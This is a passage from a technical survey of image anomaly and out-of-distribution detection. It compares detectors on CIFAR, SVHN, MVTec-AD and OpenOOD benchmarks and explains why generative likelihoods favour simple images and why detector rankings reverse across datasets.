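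The full results are below, again as AUROC in percent. CIFAR-100 has 20 groups of related classes here, and the last dataset has photographs of cats and dogs.

| Dataset | Image size in pixels | One-class SVM on pixels | One-class SVM on autoencoder codes | Transformation classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | 28×28, padded to 32×32 | 92.8 | 91.7 | 93.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 32×32 | 62.0 | 62.4 | 86.0 |
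| CIFAR-100 | 32×32 | 62.6 | 63.1 | 78.7 |
| CatsVsDogs | 64×64 | 51.7 | 52.5 | 88.8 |

Golan and El-Yaniv chose the SVM's settings to maximise its test AUROC, so the real gap is probably larger. On FashionMNIST the gap was close to zero, and the pixel SVM scored higher on three of the ten classes. A good score on small grey pictures of clothing therefore did not predict a good score on photographs.

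Learned features alone were not enough. Autoencoder codes changed the SVM's results by at most about one point, whereas learning to recognise transformations added 24 points on CIFAR-10.

The new method did worse when the normal class was varied. With CIFAR-100's group of non-insect invertebrates as the normal class, it scored 58.0%, below the pixel SVM's 65.0%.

### The neighbour rule on pretrained features

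In *Deep Nearest Neighbor Anomaly Detection*, Bergman, Cohen and Hoshen (2020) enlarged each image, passed it through a ResNet already trained to classify ImageNet, and scored it by its average squared distance in feature space to the nearest normal training images. The method needed no further training and reached an AUROC of 92.5% on CIFAR-10, against 90.1% for the best self-supervised method in their comparison.

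Replacing the 5,000 training vectors with their mean still gave 91.9%, so the neighbours mattered little and nearly all of the improvement over the pixel methods came from the features. Bergman and colleagues also state that the neighbour rule does poorly on raw images, but they give no score.

They then reversed the protocol, making nine CIFAR-10 classes normal and one the outlier. AUROC fell from 92.5% to 71.7% with the same features and images, and the transformation classifier's AUROC fell from 86.0% to 61.7%. The obvious cause is the greater variety of the normal data, which also brings the outliers closer to it. For example, a cat is easier to tell from frogs alone than from a collection that includes dogs.

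*PANDA* improved the features by fine-tuning the ImageNet network on the normal class with Deep SVDD's objective. To avoid collapse, Reiss and colleagues either stopped training early or penalised changes to the weights that mattered most for ImageNet. The method reached 96.2% on CIFAR-10.

Adding outlier exposure, which trains the network to separate the normal class from a large outside collection, raised the score to 98.9%. The collection was 80 Million Tiny Images, the source of the CIFAR images. On FashionMNIST, whose images look nothing like those in the collection, outlier exposure lowered AUROC from 95.6% to 91.8%. As with the tuning outliers in OD-test, the benefit depended on how closely the training outliers resembled the test outliers.

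Scores this high leave little room to rank newer one-class detectors on CIFAR-10. *Quantifying Statistical Significance of Deep Nearest Neighbor Anomaly Detection via Selective Inference* (2025) still applies the neighbour rule to the features of pretrained networks.

### Whether the network had already seen the "unknown" classes

A network pretrained on ImageNet has already learned from images of most of the CIFAR-10 classes. ImageNet's 1,000 classes include many dog breeds and birds, several cats, frogs, ships and trucks, and at least one kind of airliner. When a test treats ships as normal and dogs as unknown, the network has already learned to recognise both from labelled photographs, even though the detector's own training set contains no dogs.

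Bergman and colleagues call the question of whether this counts as supervision "purely philosophical", because such networks are free and need no new labels. That is reasonable if the goal is to find odd photographs of everyday objects. The question matters more if the score is meant to measure how well a detector handles a kind of object that no part of the system was trained on.

A direct test would be to retrain the network on ImageNet without the classes that resemble CIFAR-10's. Bergman and colleagues did not do this. Like Reiss and colleagues, they instead tested on images unlike ImageNet's. The table gives AUROC values from *PANDA*. DIOR contains aerial photographs, and MVTec-AD contains images of fifteen kinds of industrial products and materials, with and without defects. The rotation method is a successor to the transformation classifier.

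| Dataset | One-class SVM on pixels | Rotation method | Neighbours on ImageNet features |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 64.7 | 90.1 | 92.5 |
| FashionMNIST | 92.8 | 93.2 | 94.5 |
| DIOR | 70.7 | 73.3 | 93.0 |
| White blood cells | 75.4 | 57.7 | 87.4 |
| MVTec-AD | 70.8 | 65.5 | 86.5 |

ImageNet features also helped a lot on aerial photographs and blood cells, so familiarity with the outlier classes cannot fully explain the results, though it may account for some of the CIFAR-10 score. The comparison with the rotation method is less impressive than it looks, because cells and aerial views have no natural upright position and the blood cell test has only about 60 images for each normal class.

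Pretraining does not help every detector. When Reiss and colleagues initialised the rotation method with ImageNet weights, its AUROC on CIFAR-10 fell from 90.1% to 86.6%. The method relies on the network failing to recognise the rotation of outliers, but the pretrained network recognised it in 61.3% of outlier images, up from 51.6% without pretraining.

### Kernel PCA on deep features

Better features might help kernel methods as they helped the neighbour rule. Fang, Tao and colleagues (2024) tested this on the features of trained networks in *Kernel PCA for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. Ordinary PCA finds the directions along which ID features vary most and scores an input by how much of its feature vector lies outside them. It performs poorly on deep features because a flat subspace does not separate ID and OOD vectors well.

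Kernel PCA first applies a non-linear map $\Phi$ to the feature vector $z$, and measures what is left over after projection onto the main directions $U$:

$$s(x)=\big\lVert (I-UU^\top)(\Phi(z)-\mu)\big\rVert^2$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of the mapped ID features. The map comes from a Gaussian kernel on vectors scaled to unit length,

$$k(z,z')=\exp\!\left(-\gamma\left\lVert \frac{z}{\lVert z\rVert}-\frac{z'}{\lVert z'\rVert}\right\rVert^2\right)$$

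Sun and colleagues used the same scaling for nearest neighbours.

The computation that kernels require grows quickly with the amount of data. Comparing every pair among 5,000 images takes 25 million kernel values, and doing the same for ImageNet's training set takes more than a trillion. Fang and colleagues therefore approximated $\Phi$ with an explicit formula, and reported state-of-the-art detection on several OOD datasets and network designs.

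A follow-up, *Kernel PCA for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), keeps the kernel but builds the approximation from selected training vectors near the edge of the ID data. It reports better detection with less computation, and also tests a learned kernel. Kernels thus remain competitive for scoring deep features. This differs from the tie on CIFAR-10, where the kernels were applied only to compressed pixels.

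### Similar scores from different evidence

Two detectors can reach the same AUROC by responding to different parts of an image. MNIST-C applies fifteen kinds of corruption to MNIST, one of which inverts the pixels in a vertical stripe at each side of the digit. In the review by Ruff and colleagues, kernel density estimation, an autoencoder and a deep one-class network all detected the stripes with an AUROC of 100%. The reviewers then traced each score back to individual pixels and found that the kernel method had responded to the stripes and parts of the digit, the deep network mainly to vertical edges, and the autoencoder partly to the corners of the image.

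*The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues, 2020) measures this mismatch with a Clever Hans score, which is AUROC minus the similarity, in percent, between the pixels that drive the detector and the pixels that are anomalous. The score is named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching people's unintended gestures.

On the stripes, the deep network's Clever Hans score was 59.7, which implies a similarity of 40.3%. The stripes were not among the kernel method's three worst corruptions, so its score on them was at most 31.0 and its similarity was at least 69%. On MVTec-AD, the kernel method detected defective wood with an AUROC of 94.7%, but its similarity was only 32.1%. It was responding mostly to the grain of the wood instead of the small holes.

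They traced the kernel's behaviour to its formula. Let $d_j$ be the squared distance from $x$ to training image $j$, and $\bar d$ the average of these distances. Taking the logarithm of the kernel sum leaves the order of the scores unchanged and gives

$$s(x)=-\frac{1}{\gamma}\log\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{-\gamma d_j}=\bar d-\frac{1}{\gamma}\log\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{-\gamma(d_j-\bar d)}$$

With many pixels, the distances tend to be nearly equal. The last sum is then close to $n$, which leaves

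$$s(x)\approx \lVert x-\bar x\rVert^2+\text{constant}$$

where $\bar x$ is the average training image. The detector has become a measure of how far an image is from the average one. This fits its good results on CIFAR-10 classes with a typical colour or layout. It may also explain an odd failure on MNIST-C, where its AUROC on two kinds of blurred digits was about 8%: blurring probably brings a digit closer to the average image, so the detector ranked blurred digits as more normal than clean ones.

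The Clever Hans score also has weaknesses. It depends on the method used to trace scores back to pixels, and a detector that finds a stripe by its edges is not obviously wrong. A stronger test is to change an irrelevant property of the images and see whether detection gets worse.

*The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024; published in 2025 as *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models*) compared a soft nearest-neighbour rule on pixels with PatchCore, which applies a neighbour rule to patches of pretrained features. The comparison used the five MVTec-AD categories where the pixel rule did well. Both methods had an F1 score of 0.92. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of defects caught, and a perfect score is 1.

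Then they replaced a crude method of shrinking the photographs with a better one that smooths fine detail. F1 fell to 0.80 for the pixel rule and 0.85 for PatchCore. The pixel rule missed 26% of defective items, up from 4%. It had relied on fine-grained noise, and its scores fell for every image once that noise was gone. Some of the loss may therefore come from a threshold that no longer suited the scores, and resetting it on newly shrunk normal images might recover that part. With the new shrinking method, blurring the images before detection raised F1 to 0.93 for the pixel rule and 0.96 for PatchCore.

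## CIFAR-10 against street numbers: detection by low-level image properties

Kernel density estimation ranked blurred digits as more normal than clean ones, and deep generative models make a similar mistake with whole datasets. A generative model learns the distribution of its training images and assigns any image a likelihood $p(x)$. The obvious out-of-distribution score is $s(x)=-\log p(x)$, which is high for unlikely images. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained Glow, a network that computes this likelihood exactly, on CIFAR-10 photographs. It gave higher likelihoods to SVHN house numbers than to the photographs.

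They reported likelihoods in bits per colour value, where fewer bits mean a more likely image. CIFAR-10 test images averaged 3.46 bits and SVHN images 2.39. Over the 3,072 values in an image, the difference is about 3,300 bits. Images of a single colour needed only 0.59 bits per value.

Two other types of generative model, PixelCNN and the variational autoencoder, failed in the same way. Glow also failed when trained on FashionMNIST and tested on MNIST digits, and when trained on celebrity faces (CelebA) and tested on house numbers (SVHN). Averaging five Glow models did not help. But the failure runs in one direction only, as a Glow model trained on SVHN did not assign higher likelihoods to CIFAR-10 images than to SVHN images.

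### Why a plain image can be more likely than a training image

Suppose each pixel value in the training data follows a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a model has learned this perfectly. Its log-likelihood for a value $x$ is

$$\log p(x) = -0.92 - \tfrac{1}{2}x^2$$

If the OOD values have the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.5, the average of $x^2$ is 1 for ID values and 0.25 for OOD values, so the average log-likelihood is −1.42 for ID and −1.04 for OOD. The OOD values are more likely on average because they tend to lie closer to the peak. With a single value per image, AUROC is about 30%.

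More pixels make this worse. With 3,072 independent values per image, the squares add up to about 3,072 for an ID image and about 768 for an OOD image, and the ID sum is rarely off by more than 200. Practically every OOD image then gets a higher likelihood than every ID image, so AUROC is close to 0%. Better training would not help, because the model in this example is already perfect. If the narrow source is the ID data instead, AUROC is close to 100%, which matches Glow's one-sided failure.

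Similarly, the real datasets CIFAR-10 and SVHN have roughly the same average pixel values, but SVHN's values vary less. Summed over all pixel positions, the variances in the three colour channels are 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6 for SVHN and 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for CIFAR-10. Nalisnick and colleagues also found that lowering the contrast of images raised their likelihood. Their mathematical argument uses an approximation and covers only a restricted version of Glow, so it may not fully explain the other models.

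Smoothness matters as well as contrast. Suppose a model has learned that a pixel repeats its neighbour's value half the time, and it spreads the remaining probability evenly over the other 255 values. A repeated value then takes 1 bit to encode and a changed value takes 9. A picture in which half the pixels repeat needs 5 bits per pixel, and one in which 90% repeat needs 1.8. A model that learned this rule from photographs will therefore encode smoother pictures in fewer bits than the photographs, even if they show something else.

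Two experiments changed these properties without changing what the images show. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues, 2019) averaged random noise over larger and larger blocks, and the likelihood of the resulting images rose steadily. *The Signal in the Noise* (Bomatter, Geary and Gouk, 2026) used flow matching, a recent way of training a network to turn noise into images, and tested it on altered CIFAR-10 photographs. With the likelihood as the score, AUROC was 100% for photographs with added Gaussian noise, but 20% for blurred photographs and 19% for those with altered contrast.

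One remedy is to flag images whose likelihood is either unusually high or unusually low. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) proposed a test based on this idea in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*. The test would work perfectly in the Gaussian example, but real photographs are less uniform, and CIFAR-10 includes both very plain and very busy ones. In experiments by Bomatter and colleagues, the two-sided rule raised AUROC on SVHN from 10.5% to 79.0% but reached only 42.1% on CelebA faces, whose likelihoods overlap with those of CIFAR-10.

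### Why autoencoders reconstruct outliers

An autoencoder has to discard some information, usually fine detail. As a crude model, suppose it replaces every block of four pixels with the block's average. A block from a photograph with the values 100, 140, 90 and 150 becomes four pixels of 120, with a mean squared error of 650. A smooth block from a house number, with the values 118, 120, 121 and 121, also becomes four pixels of 120, but the error is 1.5. The house number gets the lower score even if the autoencoder has never seen one.

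*Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers* (Yoon, Choi and colleagues, 2022) reports an AUROC of 8.0% for a plain autoencoder on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, close to Glow's 6.9%. The autoencoder in OD-test had some protection against this failure because it could also flag reconstruction errors that were too low.

Part of the problem is that training lowers the reconstruction error on ID images but does nothing to keep it high elsewhere, as *Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection* (2025) points out. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (2025) shows that the region of good reconstruction can extend far beyond the training data, so an autoencoder can miss even obvious anomalies. A normalized autoencoder uses the error to define a probability distribution, so low error in one region must be balanced by higher error in others.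 In tests by Yoon and colleagues, it reached 93.5% on SVHN.

Diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images, have a related weakness. A detector can add noise to an image, let the model remove it, and use the remaining error as the score. Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026), in *DUO*, proved that for the best possible ID denoiser, the difference in average error has two parts:

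$$E_{\text{OOD}} - E_{\text{ID}} = (N_{\text{OOD}} - N_{\text{ID}}) + M, \qquad M \ge 0$$

Here $N$ is the error left by the ideal denoiser for each source, and $M$ is the extra error from using the ID denoiser on OOD images. Detection works only if the total is positive, but $N_{\text{OOD}}$ is small when the OOD images are easy to denoise.

The Gaussian example shows how the total can become negative. When noise with variance 1 is added to the single pixel values, the best ID denoiser halves the noisy value, which leaves an average squared error of 0.5 on ID values and 0.3125 on OOD values. A denoiser made for the OOD source would leave an error of 0.2 on OOD values. The first part is therefore $0.2-0.5=-0.3$, the mismatch is $0.3125-0.2=0.1125$, and the total is $-0.1875$, so the OOD values have the lower error.

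Whether this happens in practice depends on the set-up. For DDPM-OOD, a detector that scores images by diffusion reconstruction, Javid and colleagues report an AUROC of 94.4% on CIFAR-10 against SVHN. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with a Single Unconditional Diffusion Model*, Heng, Thiery and Soh (2024) report 39.0% for their own version of the method on the same pair.

### Correcting the likelihood

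Serrà and colleagues measured the complexity of an image by its compressed file size $L(x)$, in bits per colour value. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between file size and log-likelihood was between −0.90 and −0.96, depending on the model and the compression program. They then subtracted the file size from the score:

$$s(x) = -\tfrac{1}{d}\log_2 p(x) - L(x)$$

where $d$ is the number of colour values. The compressor acts as a general-purpose model of images. The trained model should encode ID images in fewer bits than the compressor needs, and it should lose this advantage on OOD images.

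The table gives AUROC in percent with CIFAR-10 as the ID data. The file-size column counts small files as OOD.

| OOD data | File size alone | Glow, before | Glow, after | PixelCNN++, before | PixelCNN++, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100.0 | 0.1 | 100.0 | 0.2 | 100.0 |
| SVHN | 92.3 | 8.3 | 95.0 | 8.3 | 92.9 |
| CelebA | 58.6 | 62.1 | 86.3 | 62.4 | 77.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 51.7 | 58.2 | 73.6 | 52.6 | 53.5 |

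The correction reversed the failure on SVHN. However, file size alone did almost as well as the corrected PixelCNN++, with no training on CIFAR-10. The only requirement is knowing in advance that the outliers are simpler than the ID images.

On CIFAR-100, where file size doesn't help, the corrected PixelCNN++ was barely better than guessing. Glow reached 73.6%, but part of that comes from the images being new to the model, whatever their class. Serrà and colleagues used Glow's training images as the ID examples, and the same score separated unseen CIFAR-10 test images from those training images with an AUROC of 61.8%, when it should have been about 50%.

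The result can also depend heavily on the compressor. For a Glow model trained on FashionMNIST, with MNIST as the outliers, the corrected score had an AUROC of 99.7% with FLIF, 84.1% with PNG and 49.3% with JPEG2000.

Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, replaced the compressor with a second generative model. They had noticed that a PixelCNN++ trained on FashionMNIST gave higher likelihoods to images with more black background, with a correlation of 0.85. So they trained a background model on copies of the ID images in which they had changed a random share of the pixels, usually 10% to 20%. This damages the objects but preserves general properties such as the amount of background. The score is

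$$s(x) = \log p_{\text{background}}(x) - \log p(x)$$

AUROC rose from 8.9% to 99.4% with FashionMNIST as the in-distribution data and MNIST as the outliers, and from 9.5% to 93.0% with CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data and SVHN as the outliers.

Ren and colleagues tuned the background model on outliers they did not test on, which avoids the main problem of a two-dataset evaluation. For CIFAR-10, the tuning outliers were greyscale copies of CIFAR-10 images. These show the same objects as the ID data, so the tuning rewarded responding to missing colour and could not reward recognising new content.

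### How the corrections fared on other models

The background ratio did badly when it was built on a different generative model, Glow. Heng and colleagues quote earlier results in which this version had an AUROC of 6.4% on CIFAR-10 against SVHN.

Newer models are still biased towards simple images. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) found that complexity strongly affects diffusion likelihoods and proposed a corrected ratio that performed about as well as the best generative detectors of the time. The bias also appears outside images. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Molecular Complexes via Diffusion Models for Irregular Graphs* (2025), likelihoods ranked eight of nine molecular datasets correctly and failed on one that contained low-complexity interactions.

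Heng and colleagues applied the file-size correction to a diffusion model, and Bomatter and colleagues applied it to flow matching. The table gives AUROC in percent.

| ID data | OOD data | Diffusion, before | Diffusion, after | Flow matching, before | Flow matching, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 9.1 | 92.1 | 10.5 | 78.2 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 99.0 | 8.0 | 98.0 | 72.9 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 81.4 | 48.5 | 72.8 | 22.4 |
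| CelebA | SVHN | 10.5 | 97.2 | 17.9 | 7.7 |

The correction helped both models on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the pair that made the problem famous, but hurt both on the two pairs where the plain likelihood had worked. Subtracting the file size makes simple images look more OOD and complex images less so, which hurts detection when the outliers are the more complex images. This does not explain why the two models gave opposite results for CelebA against SVHN. Testing only CIFAR-10 against SVHN would have missed both the worse results and the disagreement between the models.

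### High scores without recognition of content

A rule based on file size reaches 92.3% on CIFAR-10 against SVHN without any information about what the pictures show. A similar score from another detector on this pair is therefore no evidence that the detector recognises new content. The pair also does not distinguish well between good detectors. Yoon and colleagues counted at least seven with near-perfect scores on it, but those detectors differed greatly on outliers generated to fool them.

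Resizing can also create a low-level difference by accident, as it may have done in OD-test. Heng and colleagues measured the effect with a diffusion model that takes 64×64 images. They enlarged the CIFAR-10 images to fit, which blurred them, and shrank the CelebA photographs. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data and CelebA as the outliers, their detector had an AUROC of 99.9%. When they instead shrank the CelebA photographs to 32×32 and then enlarged both sets in the same way, AUROC fell to 50.2%, so the detector had been relying entirely on the blur.

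Liang and colleagues made two widely used OOD sets for the ODIN paper by shrinking photographs from TinyImageNet and from LSUN, a collection of scenes, to the size of CIFAR images. Zhang and colleagues left these resized sets out of OpenOOD because visible processing artefacts make them trivial to detect. A detector can succeed by using these artefacts rather than the subject of the photograph, just as it can use the black frames around the cropped TinyImageNet images.

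### When a low-level difference is enough

A detector that flags house numbers for their smoothness is still correct under the usual definition of OOD, because the images come from a different source than CIFAR-10.

For some uses, such a detector is enough because the low-level change is itself the fault. A factory may want to know that a camera has gone out of focus, or a hospital that a scanner's settings have changed. The detector still has to catch changes in both directions, and the plain likelihood misses blur. Bomatter and colleagues instead run the flow-matching model backwards, from image to noise, and check whether the result looks like ordinary Gaussian noise. Over 19 kinds of image corruption, this method's AUROC averaged 85%, against 59% for the likelihood, and was at least 60% on each.

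A classifier that has to reject new classes photographed with the same camera needs more than low-level differences. A detector that relies on them could accept a sharp picture of an unknown animal and reject a blurry picture of a known one. Li and colleagues argue that models should learn to cope with changes such as a different hospital's machines. If a classifier can do this, a detector that flags every such image would reject images the classifier can handle.

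CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 is a better test of this ability, because file size barely helps. Some recent diffusion-based detectors do well on it. DUO combines the reconstruction error with a measure of how strongly the network's internal features respond to small changes in the image, and sets both using ID data alone. Its AUROC was 98.6% on CIFAR-10 against SVHN and 87.6% on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100. The AUROC fell to 65.7% with CIFAR-100 as the ID data and CIFAR-10 as the outliers.

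## OpenOOD v1.5: the same detectors from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet

OD-test used images no larger than 96×96 pixels and ran no detector on a classifier's features. OpenOOD v1.5, released in 2023 and published in a journal in 2024, adds larger images and detectors that use those features. Zhang and colleagues ran about 40 methods on CIFAR and ImageNet data with shared code and fixed data splits. The suite covers methods built around a classifier and leaves out generative models. It includes a nearest-neighbour detector on features but not one on raw pixels, so its results cannot show whether the learned features are needed.

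### The benchmark

| ID data | Near-OOD test data | Far-OOD test data | Outliers for tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 | 1,000 images from 20 other TinyImageNet classes |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, TinyImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 | the same |
| ImageNet-200 | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O | 1,763 other OpenImage-O images |
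| ImageNet-1K | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O | the same |

ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset of ImageNet-1K. SSB-hard has 49,000 images from 980 classes of ImageNet-21K, the larger collection that includes ImageNet-1K. NINCO has 5,879 images that its makers checked by hand. iNaturalist has images of plant and animal species, Places365 has images of scenes, and OpenImage-O has varied photographs.

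A method with adjustable settings uses the values that give the best AUROC on held-out ID images and the tuning outliers. The tuning outliers share no classes with the test outliers, but they come from TinyImageNet and OpenImage-O, which also supply test data. This tuning procedure is stricter than a two-dataset evaluation and looser than OD-test, although Lee and Kang found that choosing a single constant this way did not inflate scores.

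For CIFAR, Zhang and colleagues sorted the outliers into near and far by what the images show. This was too ambiguous with ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so there they sorted the outliers by how well existing detectors did on them. Near-OOD detection is therefore harder on ImageNet partly because the near group was defined as the outliers that detectors did worse on.

OpenOOD v1.5 trained a ResNet-18 three times on each of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200. For ImageNet-1K it used one public ResNet-50, so those results have no measure of variation between training runs.

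### Nearest neighbours on features, and activation shaping

OpenOOD includes the $k$-nearest-neighbour rule of Sun and colleagues, which scales feature vectors to unit length. The squared distance between two unit vectors at an angle $\theta$ is $2 - 2\cos\theta$, so the rule compares only the directions of feature vectors. Sun and colleagues used $k=50$ for CIFAR-10 and $k=200$ for CIFAR-100. Unlike the Mahalanobis detector, the rule does not assume that each class forms a Gaussian cluster, and their features failed a statistical test of that assumption. On ImageNet-1K, they reported an FPR95 24.77 points lower than that of a Mahalanobis rule on the same network.

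Activation shaping, or ASH, alters the features before the classifier's last layer reads them. Djurisic, Bozanic and colleagues (2022), in *Extremely Simple Activation Shaping for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, described several versions. The one called ASH-S works as follows:

1. Add up the image's activations to get $S_1$.
2. Set every activation below the $p$-th percentile to zero, and add up the rest to get $S_2$.
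3. Multiply the remaining activations by $\exp(S_1/S_2)$.
4. Compute the logits $f_c(x)$ from the result, and use the energy score

$$s(x) = -\log \sum_c \exp f_c(x)$$

Suppose an image has ten activations that add up to 20, the largest is 8, and $p$ is 90. Only the 8 is kept, and multiplying it by the factor $\exp(20/8)\approx 12.2$ gives about 97.

Djurisic and colleagues argue that a large network's features contain far more than classification needs. This could explain why pruning does little harm to accuracy, but not why shaping helps detect outliers. In their ImageNet tests with a ResNet-50, the energy score alone had an average AUROC of 86.17%. Pruning without rescaling raised it to 89.04%, and ASH-S, which also rescales, reached 95.12%, so much of the gain came from rescaling.

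### The reversal

The table gives AUROC in percent from Zhang and colleagues. The Mahalanobis row uses the original detector, without scaling to unit length.

| Detector | CIFAR-10 near | CIFAR-10 far | ImageNet-200 near | ImageNet-200 far | ImageNet-1K near | ImageNet-1K far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.03 | 90.73 | 83.34 | 90.13 | 76.02 | 85.23 |
| ODIN | 82.87 | 87.96 | 80.27 | 91.71 | 74.75 | 89.47 |
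| Mahalanobis | 84.20 | 89.72 | 61.93 | 74.72 | 55.44 | 74.25 |
| Nearest neighbours | 90.64 | 92.96 | 81.57 | 93.16 | 71.10 | 90.18 |
| ASH | 75.27 | 78.49 | 82.38 | 93.90 | 78.17 | 95.74 |

On near-OOD data, nearest neighbours ranked first of the 20 post-hoc methods on CIFAR-10 and fifteenth of 19 on ImageNet-1K. ASH went from sixteenth to first. The two methods were 15 points apart on CIFAR-10, far more than the standard deviation across training runs, which was 0.2 points for nearest neighbours and 1.0 for ASH.

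On near-OOD data, the neighbour rule went from 2.6 points ahead of MSP on CIFAR-10 to 4.9 points behind on ImageNet-1K. But on far-OOD data, its lead grew from 2.2 points to 5.0. Someone who tested only on far-OOD data would conclude that the neighbour rule works well on ImageNet-1K.

Methods that change how the classifier is trained also did worse relative to post-hoc detectors on ImageNet-1K than on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, one such method, LogitNorm, reached 92.33% on near-OOD and 96.74% on far-OOD data, better than every post-hoc detector. On ImageNet-1K, post-hoc detectors did best on both near-OOD and far-OOD data.

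### What else changes between the datasets

Between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-1K, the images get larger, the number of classes rises from 10 to 1,000, and the classifier changes from a ResNet-18 to a ResNet-50. Classification accuracy falls from 95.06% to 76.18%, and the two benchmarks share only one outlier set, Textures. Because these differences occur together, the reversal cannot be attributed to any one of them.

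The CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 benchmarks use the same network design, image size and far-OOD data. From CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100, the neighbour rule's far-OOD AUROC fell from 92.96% to 82.40% while ASH's rose from 78.49% to 80.58%, so the neighbour rule's lead shrank from 14.5 points to 1.8. In OD-test, the neighbour method that compares pixels was the only method whose performance held steady between these datasets. The neighbour rule here compares features instead, and its AUROC probably fell because those features come from a classifier, whose accuracy dropped to 77.25% on CIFAR-100.

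ImageNet-200 and ImageNet-1K use the same outliers. From the smaller set to the larger, near-OOD scores fell by 10.5 points for the neighbour rule, 7.3 for MSP and 4.2 for ASH. This again suggests that variety in the ID data hurts the neighbour rule most, although the network also differs between the two sets.

The choice of network can matter as much as the dataset. Djurisic and colleagues reported an AUROC of 96.61% for ASH on CIFAR-10, 18 points above its far-OOD score in OpenOOD. They used a DenseNet-101, reported the pruning level that worked best, and included the resized LSUN images that OpenOOD leaves out. ASH's weak CIFAR-10 results in OpenOOD therefore may not apply to small images in general.

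Its lead on ImageNet-1K doesn't hold for every network either. ASH and ReAct, which caps large activations, were the two best post-hoc detectors on the ResNet-50. Both became much worse on two transformers, ViT-B/16 and Swin-T. The transformers classified ImageNet more accurately than the ResNet-50 (81.14% for ViT-B/16 and 81.59% for Swin-T) but were not clearly better at detection. Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because most post-hoc methods were designed for convolutional networks such as ResNets.

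### How a ranking can reverse

Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues found in *No True State-of-the-Art?* (2021) that rankings can change even when the network design and image size stay the same. They trained a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, and tested MSP, ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector on 16 pairs of ID and OOD datasets without tuning on outliers.

No method had the highest AUROC on every pair. The Mahalanobis detector came closest, beating MSP on 14 pairs and ODIN on 12. But its lead over MSP was at most 1.2 points on the six pairs with SVHN as the ID dataset. With CIFAR-100 as the ID dataset, it scored 88.1% on SVHN, compared with 80.7% for MSP, but fell behind MSP on CIFAR-10, with 75.3% to MSP's 78.1%.

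They then repeated the experiment with 10% of the training data. The Mahalanobis detector now beat MSP on only seven pairs of datasets and ODIN on only three. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data and CIFAR-100 as the outliers, its AUROC fell from 89.7% to 72.7%, while MSP's fell from 86.7% to 77.8%, which put MSP ahead.

Tajwar and colleagues blame the covariance matrix, which is hard to estimate from few images. A ResNet-34 has 512 features, so the matrix has 131,328 distinct entries to estimate from 5,000 images, a tenth of CIFAR-10's training set. The features also got worse, since classification accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 95.75% to 82.21%.

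To show that the disagreement does not depend on implementation details, they built two toy problems in the plane. Each has two ID classes and one OOD cluster. One detector is the distance to the nearest training point. The other is MSP on a linear classifier, whose top probability depends only on the distance $t$ from the boundary between the classes:

$$\max_c p_c = \frac{1}{1+e^{-at}}, \qquad a>0$$

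The farther a point lies from the boundary, the more confident the classifier is.

In the first problem, the ID classes are tight clusters around $(-10,-10)$ and $(-2,-2)$, and the OOD cluster is around $(6.5,6.5)$. The classifier's boundary runs roughly through $(-6,-6)$, halfway between the classes. Each class centre is 5.7 units from the boundary and the OOD centre is 17.7 units from it, so the classifier is more confident about every OOD point than about any ID point, and MSP's AUROC is 0%. The distance rule scores 100% because the OOD centre is 12 units from the nearer class centre, while ID points have training points close by.

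In the second problem, one class is a ring of nine points around $(-5,-5)$ with radius 2.5, plus six stray points near $(-0.8,-0.8)$. The other is a ring of 15 points around $(8,8)$ with the same radius. The ten OOD points lie near $(0,0)$, between the stray points and the second ring. Half of the ID points are for training and half for testing.

The boundary has to pass between the stray points and the second ring. If it runs about midway, the OOD points are closest to it, so the classifier is least confident about them and MSP scores 100%.

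The distance rule fails because the stray points are close to the outliers. An OOD point is typically about 1.1 units from the stray points' centre. Neighbouring points on the nine-point ring are 1.7 apart, so a test point there is at least that far from any training point. On the 15-point ring, the distance is 1.0 if an adjacent point is in the training half and at least 2.0 if neither is. Many ID points therefore look more unusual than the OOD points. Only the stray test points, about a fifth of the ID data, are reliably closer to the training data than the OOD points are. The distance rule's AUROC is 32.5%.

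A small change to the distance rule solves the second problem. Averaging the distances to each class's training points separately and taking the smaller average raises AUROC to 100%. AUROC falls to 0% if the rule averages over both classes together, because the OOD points lie between the classes.

The toy problems prove that neither kind of rule is always better, but they do not show how often each geometry occurs in a trained network. A near-OOD class that lies between ImageNet classes in feature space would resemble the second problem. That could explain why the neighbour rule lost so much more on near-OOD than on far-OOD data, but this is a conjecture.

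### Familiar classes in a new style

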